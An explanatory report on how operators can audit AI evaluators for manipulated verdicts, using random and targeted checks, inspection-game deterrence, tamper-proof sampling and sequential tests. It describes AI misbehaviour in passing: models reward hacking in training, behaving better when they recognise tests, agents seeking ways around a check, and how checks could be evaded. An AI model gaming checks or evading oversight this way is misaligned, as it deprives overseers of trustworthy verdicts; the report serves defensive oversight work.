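Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both models, so disagreement exposes 90% of each model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% get past both, and disagreement exposes only 63%.

Using a second judge from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier,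 that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% on unfamiliar kinds. A new method of manipulation would probably be more like the unfamiliar data.

Low confidence is another common clue that a verdict may be wrong, and Texas already uses it to choose answers for human scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two models that return a probability for each permitted verdict. On six of seven test sets with graded scales, low-confidence verdicts were more likely to be wrong. But when one of the models, Jev, was wrong and most confident, 96% of the verdicts from three ordinary AI judges repeated its mistake. Independent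 errors would have matched about half the time. People who checked only low-confidence or disputed verdicts would have missed almost all of these errors.

A score can also measure how far verdicts differ from other evidence, such as a pupil's earlier marks or a model's results on similar benchmarks. It can also flag unusual patterns by author, topic or time, such as a run of high marks for one author or a jump in passes after someone changed the settings. Jacob and Levitt combined both kinds of evidence in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) to find Chicago teachers who had tampered with their pupils' tests. They looked for classes with unusually large gains since the previous year and for odd answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils. The most useful sign was pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

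### When targeting wins

Suppose a batch has 100,000 verdicts, 100 of them manipulated. People have time to check 300, and they recognise every manipulated verdict they see. A random sample of 300 has a 99.7% chance of missing any given manipulated verdict, so the chance of missing all 100 is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. Random checks therefore have about a 26% chance of catching at least one.

Now suppose a score flags 1,000 verdicts and people check 300 of those at random. Each flagged manipulated verdict has a 70% chance of going unchecked. The last column of the table shows a middle option, with 150 checks on flagged verdicts and 150 random checks on the rest.

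| Manipulated verdicts flagged | 300 random checks | 300 targeted checks | 150 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| 5 | 26% | 83% | 62% |
| 1 | 26% | 30% | 27% |
| 0 | 26% | 0% | 14% |

More generally, suppose *m* of *N* verdicts are manipulated, and the score flags *F* verdicts, *k* of them manipulated. With *n* checks, the chance of missing everything is about (1 − *n*/*N*)*ᵐ* for random checks and (1 − *n*/*F*)*ᵏ* for targeted ones. When *n* is small compared with *F*, these are close to e^(−*nm*/*N*) and e^(−*nk*/*F*), so targeting wins if:

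*k*/*m* > *F*/*N*

Targeted checks beat random ones when the score flags a larger share of the manipulated verdicts than of all verdicts. Here it flags 1% of all verdicts, so the break-even point is flagging 1% of the manipulated ones. Targeted checks do slightly better even at that point, because 300 checks cover a large part of the flagged group and nobody checks the same verdict twice.

That is a low bar, but the operator doesn't know *k*. A score might flag half the cases of one kind of manipulation and none of another. Suppose the operator thinks the score flags 50 manipulated verdicts with probability *q* and otherwise flags none. Using all 300 checks on flagged verdicts succeeds with probability *q*, so it beats random checking if *q* is above 26%. The even split beats random checking if *q* is above 14%, and it beats pure targeting unless *q* is above 99.8%.

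The checks need not be split evenly between flagged and unflagged verdicts. If the score flags 50 manipulated verdicts, 57 checks of the flagged group have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The other 243 checks can then go to the unflagged group. If the score flags none of the manipulated verdicts, this raises the chance of finding at least one from 14% under an even split to 22%.

Targeting may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because 5% of the flagged verdicts are manipulated (50 of 1,000), compared with 0.1% of all verdicts. If checkers recognised only 27% of manipulated verdicts at the lower prevalence, as players did with the rarest items in the phone game, 300 random checks would have about an 8% chance of catching at least one, instead of 26%.

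### Sampling each group separately

An operator who suspects that manipulation is concentrated, but doesn't know where, can use stratified sampling. This means dividing the verdicts into groups, for example by topic, author or day, and drawing a random sample from each.

Suppose the 100,000 verdicts cover nine topics with 11,000 verdicts each and a tenth with only 1,000, and all 100 manipulated verdicts are in the small topic. A random sample of 300 would include only about three verdicts from that topic. Checking 30 from every topic instead raises the chance of finding a manipulated verdict from 26% to 96%, because one in ten of the small topic's verdicts is manipulated. If all 100 are in one of the large topics, checking 30 from every topic lowers the chance from 26% to 24%.

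Grouping helps because the small group gets more than its proportional share of checks. If the batch had 100 equally sized topics, each would get three checks, and the chance of finding manipulation confined to one topic would be 27%, hardly better than without grouping.

Checking groups separately also helps when checkers can only count disagreements, as with the favoured model in the earlier benchmark. If people disagree with 10% of honest verdicts, the 100 manipulated ones can raise the disagreement rate in the small topic to 20%. About 130 checks of that topic are enough to distinguish 20% from 10%, with the same 5% error rates as before.

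### Rescreening cervical smears

Medical laboratories have compared the two kinds of check directly. Technicians examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, for cancer or changes that could lead to it. US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen 10% of the smears they pass as normal. According to *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (1999), that 10% includes some smears chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. In the 1990s the company NeoPath developed AutoPap, a machine that scored every smear and selected the most suspicious for rescreening.

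Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested the system on 14,914 smears at six centres. Technicians rescreened every slide, so the researchers could also see which missed cases the machine had not flagged. The 10% of slides with the highest scores contained missed cases at three to five times the rate of a random 10%. They included 35% of all missed cases and 52% of the more serious ones. In normal use, nobody would have rescreened the slides containing the other 65%. Patten worked for NeoPath, so the result should be treated with some caution.

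In the example of 100,000 verdicts, a score of that quality might flag 10,000, including 35 of the 100 manipulated ones. Checking 300 of the flagged verdicts would then have a 66% chance of finding at least one manipulated verdict, compared with 26% for 300 random checks across all the verdicts.

In a later trial with 25,124 slides, ordinary rescreening found 11 missed cases and rescreening with AutoPap found 80 (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001, *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*). The false-negative rate was 73% for ordinary rescreening and 34% with AutoPap. A rescreener who misses 73% of abnormal slides will find few of them no matter how the laboratory chooses the sample.

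The machine was first used to choose which human verdicts to check. In 1998, US regulators approved a modified version for primary screening, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. In that role, it was an evaluator that needed checking itself.

### Retesting suspicious classrooms

In spring 2002, Chicago's school district let Jacob and Levitt help choose 117 classes to take a second, closely supervised version of a standardised test. The district chose 72 because their answers looked suspicious and four because of anonymous tip-offs. It chose the other 41 for comparison, some at random and some because they had made large gains with ordinary-looking answers. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on this test.

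| Reason for the retest | Average change in reading score |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip-off | −6.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | small rise |
| Random choice (reading and mathematics combined) | −2.3 |

The small drop in the random group suggests that the larger drop in the suspicious classes wasn't mainly due to pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count. Lower effort should have reduced scores by about the same amount in both groups. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt had estimated that 3% to 5% of classrooms cheated each year, so 117 random retests would have included only about four to six cheating classrooms.

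None of the four classes with tip-offs would have qualified for a retest on its anomaly score alone. Their results fell more on the retest than those of the randomly chosen classes, which suggests that the score missed some cheating, though four classes is a very small sample.

Most of the useful information was at the very top of the ranking. Classes in the most suspicious 1% lost about 14 points more on the retest than classes below the 90th percentile, while those between the 90th and 99th percentiles lost only about a third as much. An operator who can make only a few checks should probably start with the highest scores instead of spreading targeted checks evenly over a long list.

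### Choosing tax returns to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used both methods. It audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it separately audits returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used simulations to compare ways of choosing which returns to audit. They drew on random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

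| How the method chose returns | Unreported tax found | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 | Bias in estimated average underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |
| Highest scores | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Highest scores, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| At random, with higher chances for higher scores | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |

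The method in the last row groups returns by predicted underreporting, chooses the higher-risk groups more often and draws at random within each group. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. The method found almost as much money as choosing the returns with the highest scores, with almost no bias, but its estimates varied about twice as much from run to run as those from a fully random sample.

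The scores more than tripled the money found but raised the share of audits that changed the tax by at least $200 only from 47% to 64%. Underreporting was so common that even a perfect score could only have roughly doubled that share. If 0.1% of verdicts are manipulated, a good score can multiply the rate of finds many times, as in the example of 100,000 verdicts.

The IRS now divides its research audits in a similar way. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS examined about 14,200 randomly selected returns for tax year 2015. For 2021, it selected 1,500 at random within subgroups and another 2,500 for their high predicted change in tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make estimates of unpaid tax less certain. The 2021 sample includes fewer than 500 returns claiming a tax credit for low-income workers, down from more than 2,500.

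Neither random nor targeted audits find what examiners can't recognise. The IRS adjusts its estimate of underreported individual income tax for evasion and errors that examiners miss, which raises it from $145 billion to $278 billion. If the adjustment is right, examiners find only about half of the underreported tax, even in audits meant to check the whole return.

### AI judges and AI training

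When people check an AI judge's decisions, choosing the uncertain ones can be only slightly better than choosing at random. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used a limited number of human checks to correct an AI judge's preferences between answers to coding questions. The judge agreed with people on 63.6% of comparisons before correction, 66.9% after people checked uncertain comparisons, and 66.4% after they checked random ones. Choosing by uncertainty helped only when the system could estimate uncertainty well. Without the step that trains the system to represent the answers, random choice did better, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

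Targeting made a much bigger difference in an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on LeetCode programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a test that it could trick graded them. A stricter automatic test, standing in for the human checker, rechecked about a third of the passes and penalised the false ones. At the start, the model cheated in about 24% of the programs.

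Training reinforces programs that score above the average for their problem, so a passing program strongly influences what the model learns if it is the only one of the 16 to pass, but has little influence if nearly all of them do. Li and colleagues therefore applied the strict test first to the problems with the fewest passes. They trained the model three times with each of the first three plans below.

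| Which passes the strict test rechecked | Programs that cheated in the last ten of 40 training steps |
|---|---|
| Those on problems with the fewest passes | near zero |
| Those on randomly ordered problems | 36% to 52% |
| Individual passes chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| None | 53% |

The targeted plan also needed about half as many strict tests as the random plans. Its budget was a fixed share of the passes, and there were fewer passes once the cheating stopped.

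The random plans easily detected the cheating. In the first five steps, about 45% of the strict tests on randomly ordered problems caught a false pass, compared with 55% to 63% for the targeted plan. The plans differed more in how much each catch affected the training. The experiment is therefore good evidence for directing checks to where a false reward does the most harm, but weak evidence about finding one manipulated verdict in a thousand.

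Targeting did not always work. When the strict test covered only 10% of passes, the targeted plan left cheating at 40% to 45%. The results also depended on the penalty for cheating, which normally put a caught program's score as far below an honest failure as a pass was above it. When a caught program instead received the same score as an honest failure, rechecking the eight problems with the fewest passes did no better than rechecking eight at random, leaving cheating at 46% compared with 42%.

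Random checks could also stop the cheating if the researchers enlarged each correction to account for the passes that nobody rechecked. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, this brought cheating down to about 2% or less, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted checks. Li and colleagues tested only small models and assumed that the strict test made no mistakes, which isn't true of human checkers.

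### What the score leaves out

Researchers learned what AutoPap missed only because technicians also rescreened the slides it had not selected. An operator who checks only flagged verdicts cannot learn what the flagging missed. If 50 of the 1,000 flagged verdicts are manipulated, 300 checks will find about 15 of them but provide no evidence about the other 99,000 verdicts. *Transect* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing tests of AI agents, likewise warns that targeted selection limits what reviewed cases can show about the whole run.

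Random checks of the unflagged verdicts provide some of the missing evidence, though 150 are not many. If all 150 are clean, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the manipulated share at 2%, or almost 2,000 verdicts. If all 3,000 checks across 20 similar batches were clean, the limit would fall to 0.1%, provided the evaluator and the submissions had not changed.

Random checks also help keep the score up to date. A score trained only on what targeted checks have found will flag more of the same. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS uses its random research audits, not its targeted ones, to build the score that selects returns for enforcement. An operator can likewise train the score on the results of random checks, including any manipulation they find. When such finds are rare, planted examples can supplement them, subject to the limits described earlier.

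### Patterns that appear by chance

Searching for suspicious patterns creates false leads, because some groups of verdicts will look unusual by chance. Suppose an operator tests 41 unrelated properties, such as topic, length or time of day, and treats a pattern as real if chance would produce it only 5% of the time. Even with an honest evaluator, there is an 88% chance that at least one property will look suspicious.

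In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose JANUS, a method for screening out patterns that arise by chance. For each property, it compares a model's error rates on items with and without that property. It then shuffles the labels to create decoy properties with no real connection to the errors, to see how large a difference chance can produce. A pattern that stands out from the decoys must also appear on a separate set of items, in the same direction and with a difference of at least ten percentage points.

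In simulations with 41 properties and no real patterns, at least one false pattern passed the decoy stage 23% of the time. The check on separate items cut this to 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an older and widely used correction for testing many patterns, the rate after the same second check was 1.4%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate only to 3.7%.

Strict screening makes real patterns easier to miss. With 115 items and 41 properties, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be about 46 points for JANUS to find it in 80% of simulations. An operator who screens a few hundred human checks for dozens of patterns can therefore expect to miss all but the most obvious ones.

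It is better to choose a few plausible patterns in advance, then use new verdicts to test any that stand out. If one topic has an unusually high rate of disagreement, the operator can randomly check about 130 new verdicts from that topic, enough to tell a rate of 20% from the usual 10%. Rechecking the verdicts that first raised the suspicion can't replace this test, because the operator chose the topic based on those verdicts.

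## What changes when the manipulator knows how checks are chosen?

A manipulator who knows which verdicts people will check can tamper with only the others, but one who knows only the chance of a check can't tell which verdicts are safe to change. An operator can therefore publish its audit rate, provided that nobody can predict or influence the draw. Publishing the rate may help, because people who expect checks have less reason to cheat.

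### Why a fixed schedule fails

Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector cannot check everything and an inspectee may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s.

Suppose an operator can check one of two batches each week, and a check always finds any manipulation in it. A manipulator gains 1 if the manipulation goes undetected, loses 1 if the operator finds it, and gets 0 by staying honest. If the operator always checks the same batch, the manipulator alters the other one and gains 1 every week.

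Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed a game of this kind in 1962. In his version, before deciding what to do next, the inspectee learns whether the inspector has used an inspection. The operator's best plan is then to check the first batch with probability 1/3. If the manipulator changes the first batch, the expected gain is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. If the manipulator waits, there is a 1/3 chance that the operator has already used its check, which makes the second batch safe to change, so the expected gain is again 1/3.

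If the operator keeps its checks secret until the week is over, it can choose which batch to check by tossing a coin. The manipulator's expected gain is then 1/2 − 1/2, or zero, whichever batch it changes. Keeping past checks secret is therefore valuable in itself. An operator with a monthly budget also shouldn't use it up by the 20th, because anyone who notices can manipulate verdicts freely for the rest of the month.

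### How high the audit rate has to be

For a single manipulated verdict, let *g* be the gain if nobody notices, *L* the loss if someone does, and *a* the audit rate. If checkers recognise every manipulated verdict they see, the expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *L*

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when:

*a* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%. When checkers miss some manipulation, the probability of detection is the audit rate multiplied by checker sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 50% doubles the audit rate needed.

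| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Audit rate that deters, perfect checkers | Checkers who recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| 4 times | 20% | 40% |
| 9 times | 10% | 20% |
| 99 times | 1% | 2% |

Enough random checks to detect manipulation may still be too few to deter it, because deterrence depends on the share of verdicts checked, while detection depends mainly on the number. In a batch of 10,000 verdicts with 100 manipulated, 294 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one manipulated verdict. But if 100 different people each manipulated one verdict, each would have only about a 3% chance of being checked. That deters them only if the penalty for getting caught is at least about 33 times what they stand to gain.

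A person who manipulates several verdicts runs a larger risk. Suppose someone changes *k* verdicts for a total gain of *G*, and a single find costs them *L* and cancels the whole gain. Cheating stops paying when the chance of escaping every check, about (1 − *a*)*ᵏ*, falls below *L*/(*G* + *L*), so the threshold becomes:

*a* > 1 − (*L*/(*G* + *L*))^(1/*k*)

*L* is 9 throughout the table. In the middle column, each manipulated verdict is worth 1. In the last column, the manipulated verdicts are worth 1 as a complete set and nothing otherwise, as when a model needs 20 false passes to reach the top of a benchmark.

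| Manipulated verdicts | Threshold if each is worth 1 | Threshold if all together are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.1% |

An operator can rely on the middle column only if manipulators have to cheat on a large scale. At an audit rate of 8%, a manipulator can expect to lose by cheating ten times but to gain by cheating once, so a cautious one will stop after the first. The lower thresholds also disappear if manipulators keep what they gained before being caught, because the original 10% threshold then applies to each new manipulation separately.

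Audit rates can vary with what a manipulator stands to gain. If the loss from being caught is fixed at 9, a change worth 0.1 needs an audit rate of about 1%, a change worth 1 needs 10%, and a change worth 9 needs 50%. An exam board could publish rates like these for small mark changes, passes and prizes. Candidates would know where checks are rarer but gain nothing by cheating there.

A rule that checks only verdicts with high anomaly scores lacks this property. Anyone who learns how the score works can try to stay below the cut-off, where no verdicts are checked. The manipulator may learn the cut-off without a leak, by noticing which past submissions were checked. In the earlier example, which split 300 checks between flagged and unflagged verdicts, the random half still covers what the score misses.

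### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

If nobody cheats, the checks find nothing and the operator will be tempted to save money by skipping them, which makes cheating worthwhile again. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The operator checks at exactly the threshold rate, which leaves the manipulator indifferent between cheating and honesty. The manipulator cheats just often enough to make a check worth its cost, which is 1% of the time if a check costs $10 and an unnoticed manipulation does $1,000 of damage.

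In that outcome, a harsher penalty lowers the audit rate at which cheating stops being worthwhile, so the operator checks less and the manipulator still cheats 1% of the time.

The operator does better by announcing a rate slightly above the threshold and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. If the threshold is 10%, auditing 11% takes little extra work and gives a manipulator who believes the announcement no reason to cheat. Michael Maschler analysed the advantage of this kind of commitment in 1966. Von Stengel later studied a more general version of Dresher's game and found that an inspector who commits to a strategy can keep the other player acting legally as long as inspections remain.

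A plan to check 11% of verdicts can't deter a manipulator who doesn't know about it, so the operator has to announce the rate credibly. The operator could write the rate into a contract with an outside checker or publish the number of checks after every batch.

### Do people respond to the risk of a check?

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this directly in an experiment with more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

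Both an earlier audit and a letter made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but neither affected income that someone else, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the authority. People evaded almost no tax on that income to begin with, because a false return would contradict the other report. This is good evidence that people respond to the risk of an audit. But a personal letter is much harder to ignore than an audit rate on an exam board's website, so a published rate could have a smaller effect.

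The Danish results also suggest that the protected copies of submissions described earlier can deter record tampering better than extra checks, because any altered record would contradict its copy. The copies don't help against hidden text, because they would contain it too.

AS 2301, the PCAOB's standard on responding to risk, requires financial auditors to vary some of their procedures from year to year in ways the company can't foresee. For instance, they can arrive unannounced or test items too small to fall within their usual selection. Otherwise, staff who have watched several audits may learn that nobody looks at invoices below a certain amount. The standard shows that the profession takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure how much fraud this unpredictability prevents.

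The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement aims both to detect diverted nuclear material in time and to deter diversion through "the risk of early detection". The agency's inspectors measure randomly chosen items and compare the results with the plant's records, which Avenhaus and colleagues call data verification. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms each, someone would have to empty four of them to get that much. Measuring 87 containers at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one of the four, even if the person diverting the plutonium knows that 87 will be measured, because they don't know which 87.

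*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection plan as one that induces legal behaviour. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) adds that if deterrence fails, the inspector wants to detect the violation as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. The deterrent effect of nuclear safeguards is hard to measure, because a state that never planned to divert plutonium looks the same as one that inspections discouraged.

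### Rewarding careful graders

Students who grade each other's work pose a related problem. They may save effort by guessing instead of reading, and a teaching assistant has time to recheck only some of the grades. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a simple scheme. An assistant regrades each assignment with a fixed probability and rewards the student for agreeing. If there is no check, the student gets a constant reward. Honest grading becomes the best choice, whatever other students do, once the probability of a check exceeds:

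cost of careful grading / (expected reward if careful and checked − expected reward if guessing and checked)

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that comparing the grades students give with one another doesn't reduce the number of trusted checks needed, under any of the general-purpose schemes of this type they knew of. Students can agree without reading carefully, for example by all grading on length or the number of spelling mistakes. If everyone does so, a student who reads the essay properly gets a lower reward for disagreeing. Breaking up such a group takes at least as many trusted checks as motivating a single student to read carefully.

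AI judges could also share a preference for something superficial, which is a risk for operators who rely on agreement among several of them. The proof concerns agents who weigh rewards against effort, so it applies to AI judges only by analogy.

In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) give a version for pass-or-fail grades, in which only checked students can earn a reward. The required checking rate depends heavily on how easily a student can match the assistant's grade by guessing. Suppose students and assistants each judge 90% of assignments correctly, and the reward for a match is worth 20 times the effort of grading. If 60% of the assignments deserve to pass, a careful student matches the assistant 82% of the time, and one who passes everything matches 58% of the time. The assistant then has to check 21% of the grades to make careful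 grading worth the effort. If 80% deserve to pass, a student who passes everything matches 74% of the time, and the required rate rises to 63%.

The checking rate can be lower if it depends on the grade. In the first case, checking 14% of passing grades and 19% of failing grades, or about 16% of all grades, is enough to keep a single grader honest. Zarkoob and colleagues warn that such rules can give students new ways to manipulate the system, so they choose rates that keep honesty the best choice for each student. An operator who checks failing grades more often simply because they look important can't be sure of this.

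### Whom deterrence reaches

Penalties work best on people with something to lose, such as a student's qualification or a researcher's reputation. If losing every submission to a conference would hurt a research group nine times as much as one dishonest acceptance would help it, a 10% audit rate should deter the group. But someone who submits once under a false name loses almost nothing if caught, so even a very high audit rate may not deter them.

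A severe penalty also requires better evidence. People disagree with even an honest evaluator on many items, and a difference of opinion about an essay can't justify expelling a student. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that a checker both recognises the manipulation and can prove who was responsible. If checkers recognise half of the manipulated verdicts and can prove responsibility for half of those, meeting the 10% threshold requires an audit rate of 40%.

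It is unsettled whether a compromised AI model responds to penalties at all. Penalties during training change what a model does, as in the experiment with programming problems, but they work by altering the model. Deterring a finished model would require it to weigh the risk of a check. A model might also value the outcome it is steering towards far more than it minds retraining or replacement. In the formula, *g* would then be very large compared with *L*, and the threshold would be close to 100%.

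In the 2026 OpenAI incident, agents avoided one shortcut because they expected a check, which suggests that some AI systems consider the risk of detection. But the agents then looked for ways around the check. An operator who worries about a compromised model should therefore assume that checks won't deter it, and plan enough of them to detect the manipulation. If students or authors might also cheat, the operator can calculate how many checks are needed to deter them and how many are needed to detect manipulation by the model, then use the larger number.

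### Keeping random checks random

The detection probabilities for random checks and the deterrence threshold all assume that nobody can influence which verdicts are drawn. The first safeguard is to fix the verdicts before drawing the sample. For example, at the end of each day the operator can put all the day's verdicts in a numbered file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents. Changing even one verdict would change the code, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it hasn't been altered. The hash reveals nothing useful about the verdicts before the file is released.

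An operator who has to act on verdicts immediately can make a separate draw for each verdict as soon as the system stores it. For a safety gate, the draw has to come after the verdict but before the action.

The second safeguard concerns the number that starts the random number generator, which programmers call a seed (unrelated to seed items). The same number always produces the same sample, so outsiders can repeat the draw to confirm it. But anyone who can choose the number can also choose the sample. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of catching a manipulation. An insider who knows which verdicts are false can try starting numbers until the sample misses them all. This takes 20 attempts on average, which a computer can make in well under a second. Raising the detection probability to 99% only increases the average to 100 attempts.

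Election officials in Colorado solve this by rolling ten-sided dice in public. Organisations that can't meet can each contribute a number and add the numbers together. Each should publish a hash of its number before any are revealed, because otherwise the last to reveal could pick a number that gives a convenient total. As long as one organisation chooses at random and keeps its number secret until the others have published their hashes, the others can't control the total. The rule for turning the total into a sample also has to be public beforehand, and nobody should be able to discard a draw and start again.

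Checkers then need the original items. A cleaned-up copy of an essay may omit the text that influenced the evaluator. If the items come from a system that the manipulator controls, they may not be genuine even if they were drawn at random. The operator can send submissions to the checkers directly from the storage system that received them.

Finally, the checkers have to be independent of the evaluator. Someone whose bonus depends on the evaluator's success has a reason to explain away what looks wrong. Checkers who save time by asking an AI model for an opinion are a less obvious problem, particularly if the same model gave the verdict. If a third of the checks are done this way and never catch anything, the number of checks needed at 1% prevalence rises from 299 to 448. The operator may not notice, because these checkers appear fast and their agreement with the evaluator looks reassuring.

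### When checkers need to see inside the model

Some manipulated verdicts look plausible on their own. Goyal and colleagues created an extreme case in their experiment with small classifiers. They replaced each altered answer with the classifier's output on a similar input, chosen so that the answer flipped while the classifier's confidence stayed about the same.

When the neural networks acting as detectors were given only the query and the yes-or-no answer, they ranked altered answers as more suspicious than honest ones half the time, no better than guessing. More queries and computing power made no difference. Averaged over budgets, access to the classifier's raw score raised that rate by 8 percentage points. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 6 points and access to the one nearest the input added 5, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Once the detectors had some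 of this extra access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

A person checking essay marks has an advantage over the detectors, which had no independent standard to compare the answers with. The person can read the essay and form their own opinion of the right mark. This advantage shrinks when honest opinions vary so widely that almost any verdict is plausible. Extra random checks may then add little, and it is more useful to have a protected record of what the evaluator returned, or to see what happened inside it.

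Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to spot lies by four large language models. Detectors given 3,000 examples but only the models' text and word probabilities ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply 90% of the time. Detectors with access to one hidden layer reached 92% with only 100 examples. Those with the most data and full access scored 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged 67% on other kinds. For some kinds, more access or more examples made the detectors worse.

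None of these controlled experiments involved an AI evaluator with a hidden preference. But they suggest that an operator who rents a model and sees only its answers can't make up for every limit on access by paying for more human checks. Operators with access to the model's internals still need those checks, because the next manipulation may not resemble the examples the detector learned from.

### Seed items that the evaluator recognises

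An AI evaluator may recognise a seed item as a test and judge it more carefully than ordinary work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening.

Good results on seeds are weaker evidence if the evaluator can recognise the seeds. If 300 seeds all receive the right verdict, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of manipulated verdicts at 1%, provided the seeds resemble ordinary work. If the evaluator recognised half of them and behaved well on those, only the other 150 count, and the limit rises to 2%. If it recognised all of them, the results put no limit on manipulation in the rest of its work. The operator usually doesn't know how many it recognised. Wrong verdicts on seeds still indicate a problem, whether or not the evaluator recognised them.

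A model's behaviour can change a lot when it is told that it is being tested. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave one of Anthropic's models a task that it could complete with an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The experiment used a single task and an agent rather than an evaluator, but a test that the model recognised would have understated this behaviour by a factor of about five.

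Random checks of ordinary verdicts largely avoid the problem. The operator draws the sample after the evaluator has given its verdicts, so the evaluator could behave better on the checked items only by predicting the draw. If people never check a certain kind of item, an evaluator that learns from the results of past checks might detect this, so every kind of item needs some chance of selection.

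## When should checking be stepped up, and what should a find trigger?

An operator should step up checking when human checkers disagree with the evaluator more often than they would with a sound one, when the evaluator or its source of items changes, and while a model is training on its verdicts. One confirmed manipulated verdict is reason enough to recheck earlier verdicts and, unless the cause clearly lies with a single submitter, to suspend the evaluator.

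### What gets through before the first find

Verdicts usually arrive in a steady stream, and manipulation continues until someone finds it. If people check each verdict with probability *a* and recognise every manipulated one they check, an average of (1 − *a*)/*a* manipulated verdicts get through before they catch one. That is 19 at an audit rate of 5%, as in the earlier example, and 99 at 1%. If checkers recognise only half of the manipulated verdicts they see, the average at 5% rises to 39.

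These figures assume that people check each verdict as soon as the operator samples it. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts a day, ten of them manipulated, and people check 5%. The sample will include a manipulated verdict after about two days. If people take two weeks to check it, the evaluator will produce another 140 manipulated verdicts. Doubling the audit rate would reduce the total by about ten, while checking sampled verdicts within a day would reduce it by about 130.

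### Testing after every check

If checkers can recognise manipulation on sight, one find is enough to show that the evaluator is compromised. If they can only count disagreements with the evaluator, the operator has to decide how many are too many. The earlier examples used a fixed number of checks, but an operator can often decide sooner by reassessing the evidence after each check. One method for doing this is the sequential probability ratio test, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s.

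Suppose people disagree with an honest evaluator on 10% of items in some topic and would disagree with a compromised one on 20%. The operator starts with a score of 1. A disagreement is twice as likely if the evaluator is compromised (20% against 10%), so it doubles the score. An agreement is slightly less likely (80% against 90%), so it multiplies the score by 8/9. For error rates of 5% each way, the operator concludes that the evaluator is compromised if the score reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and that it is sound if the score falls to 1/19. One run might go like this:

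| Checks so far | Disagreements so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 29 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 8 | 19.2 |

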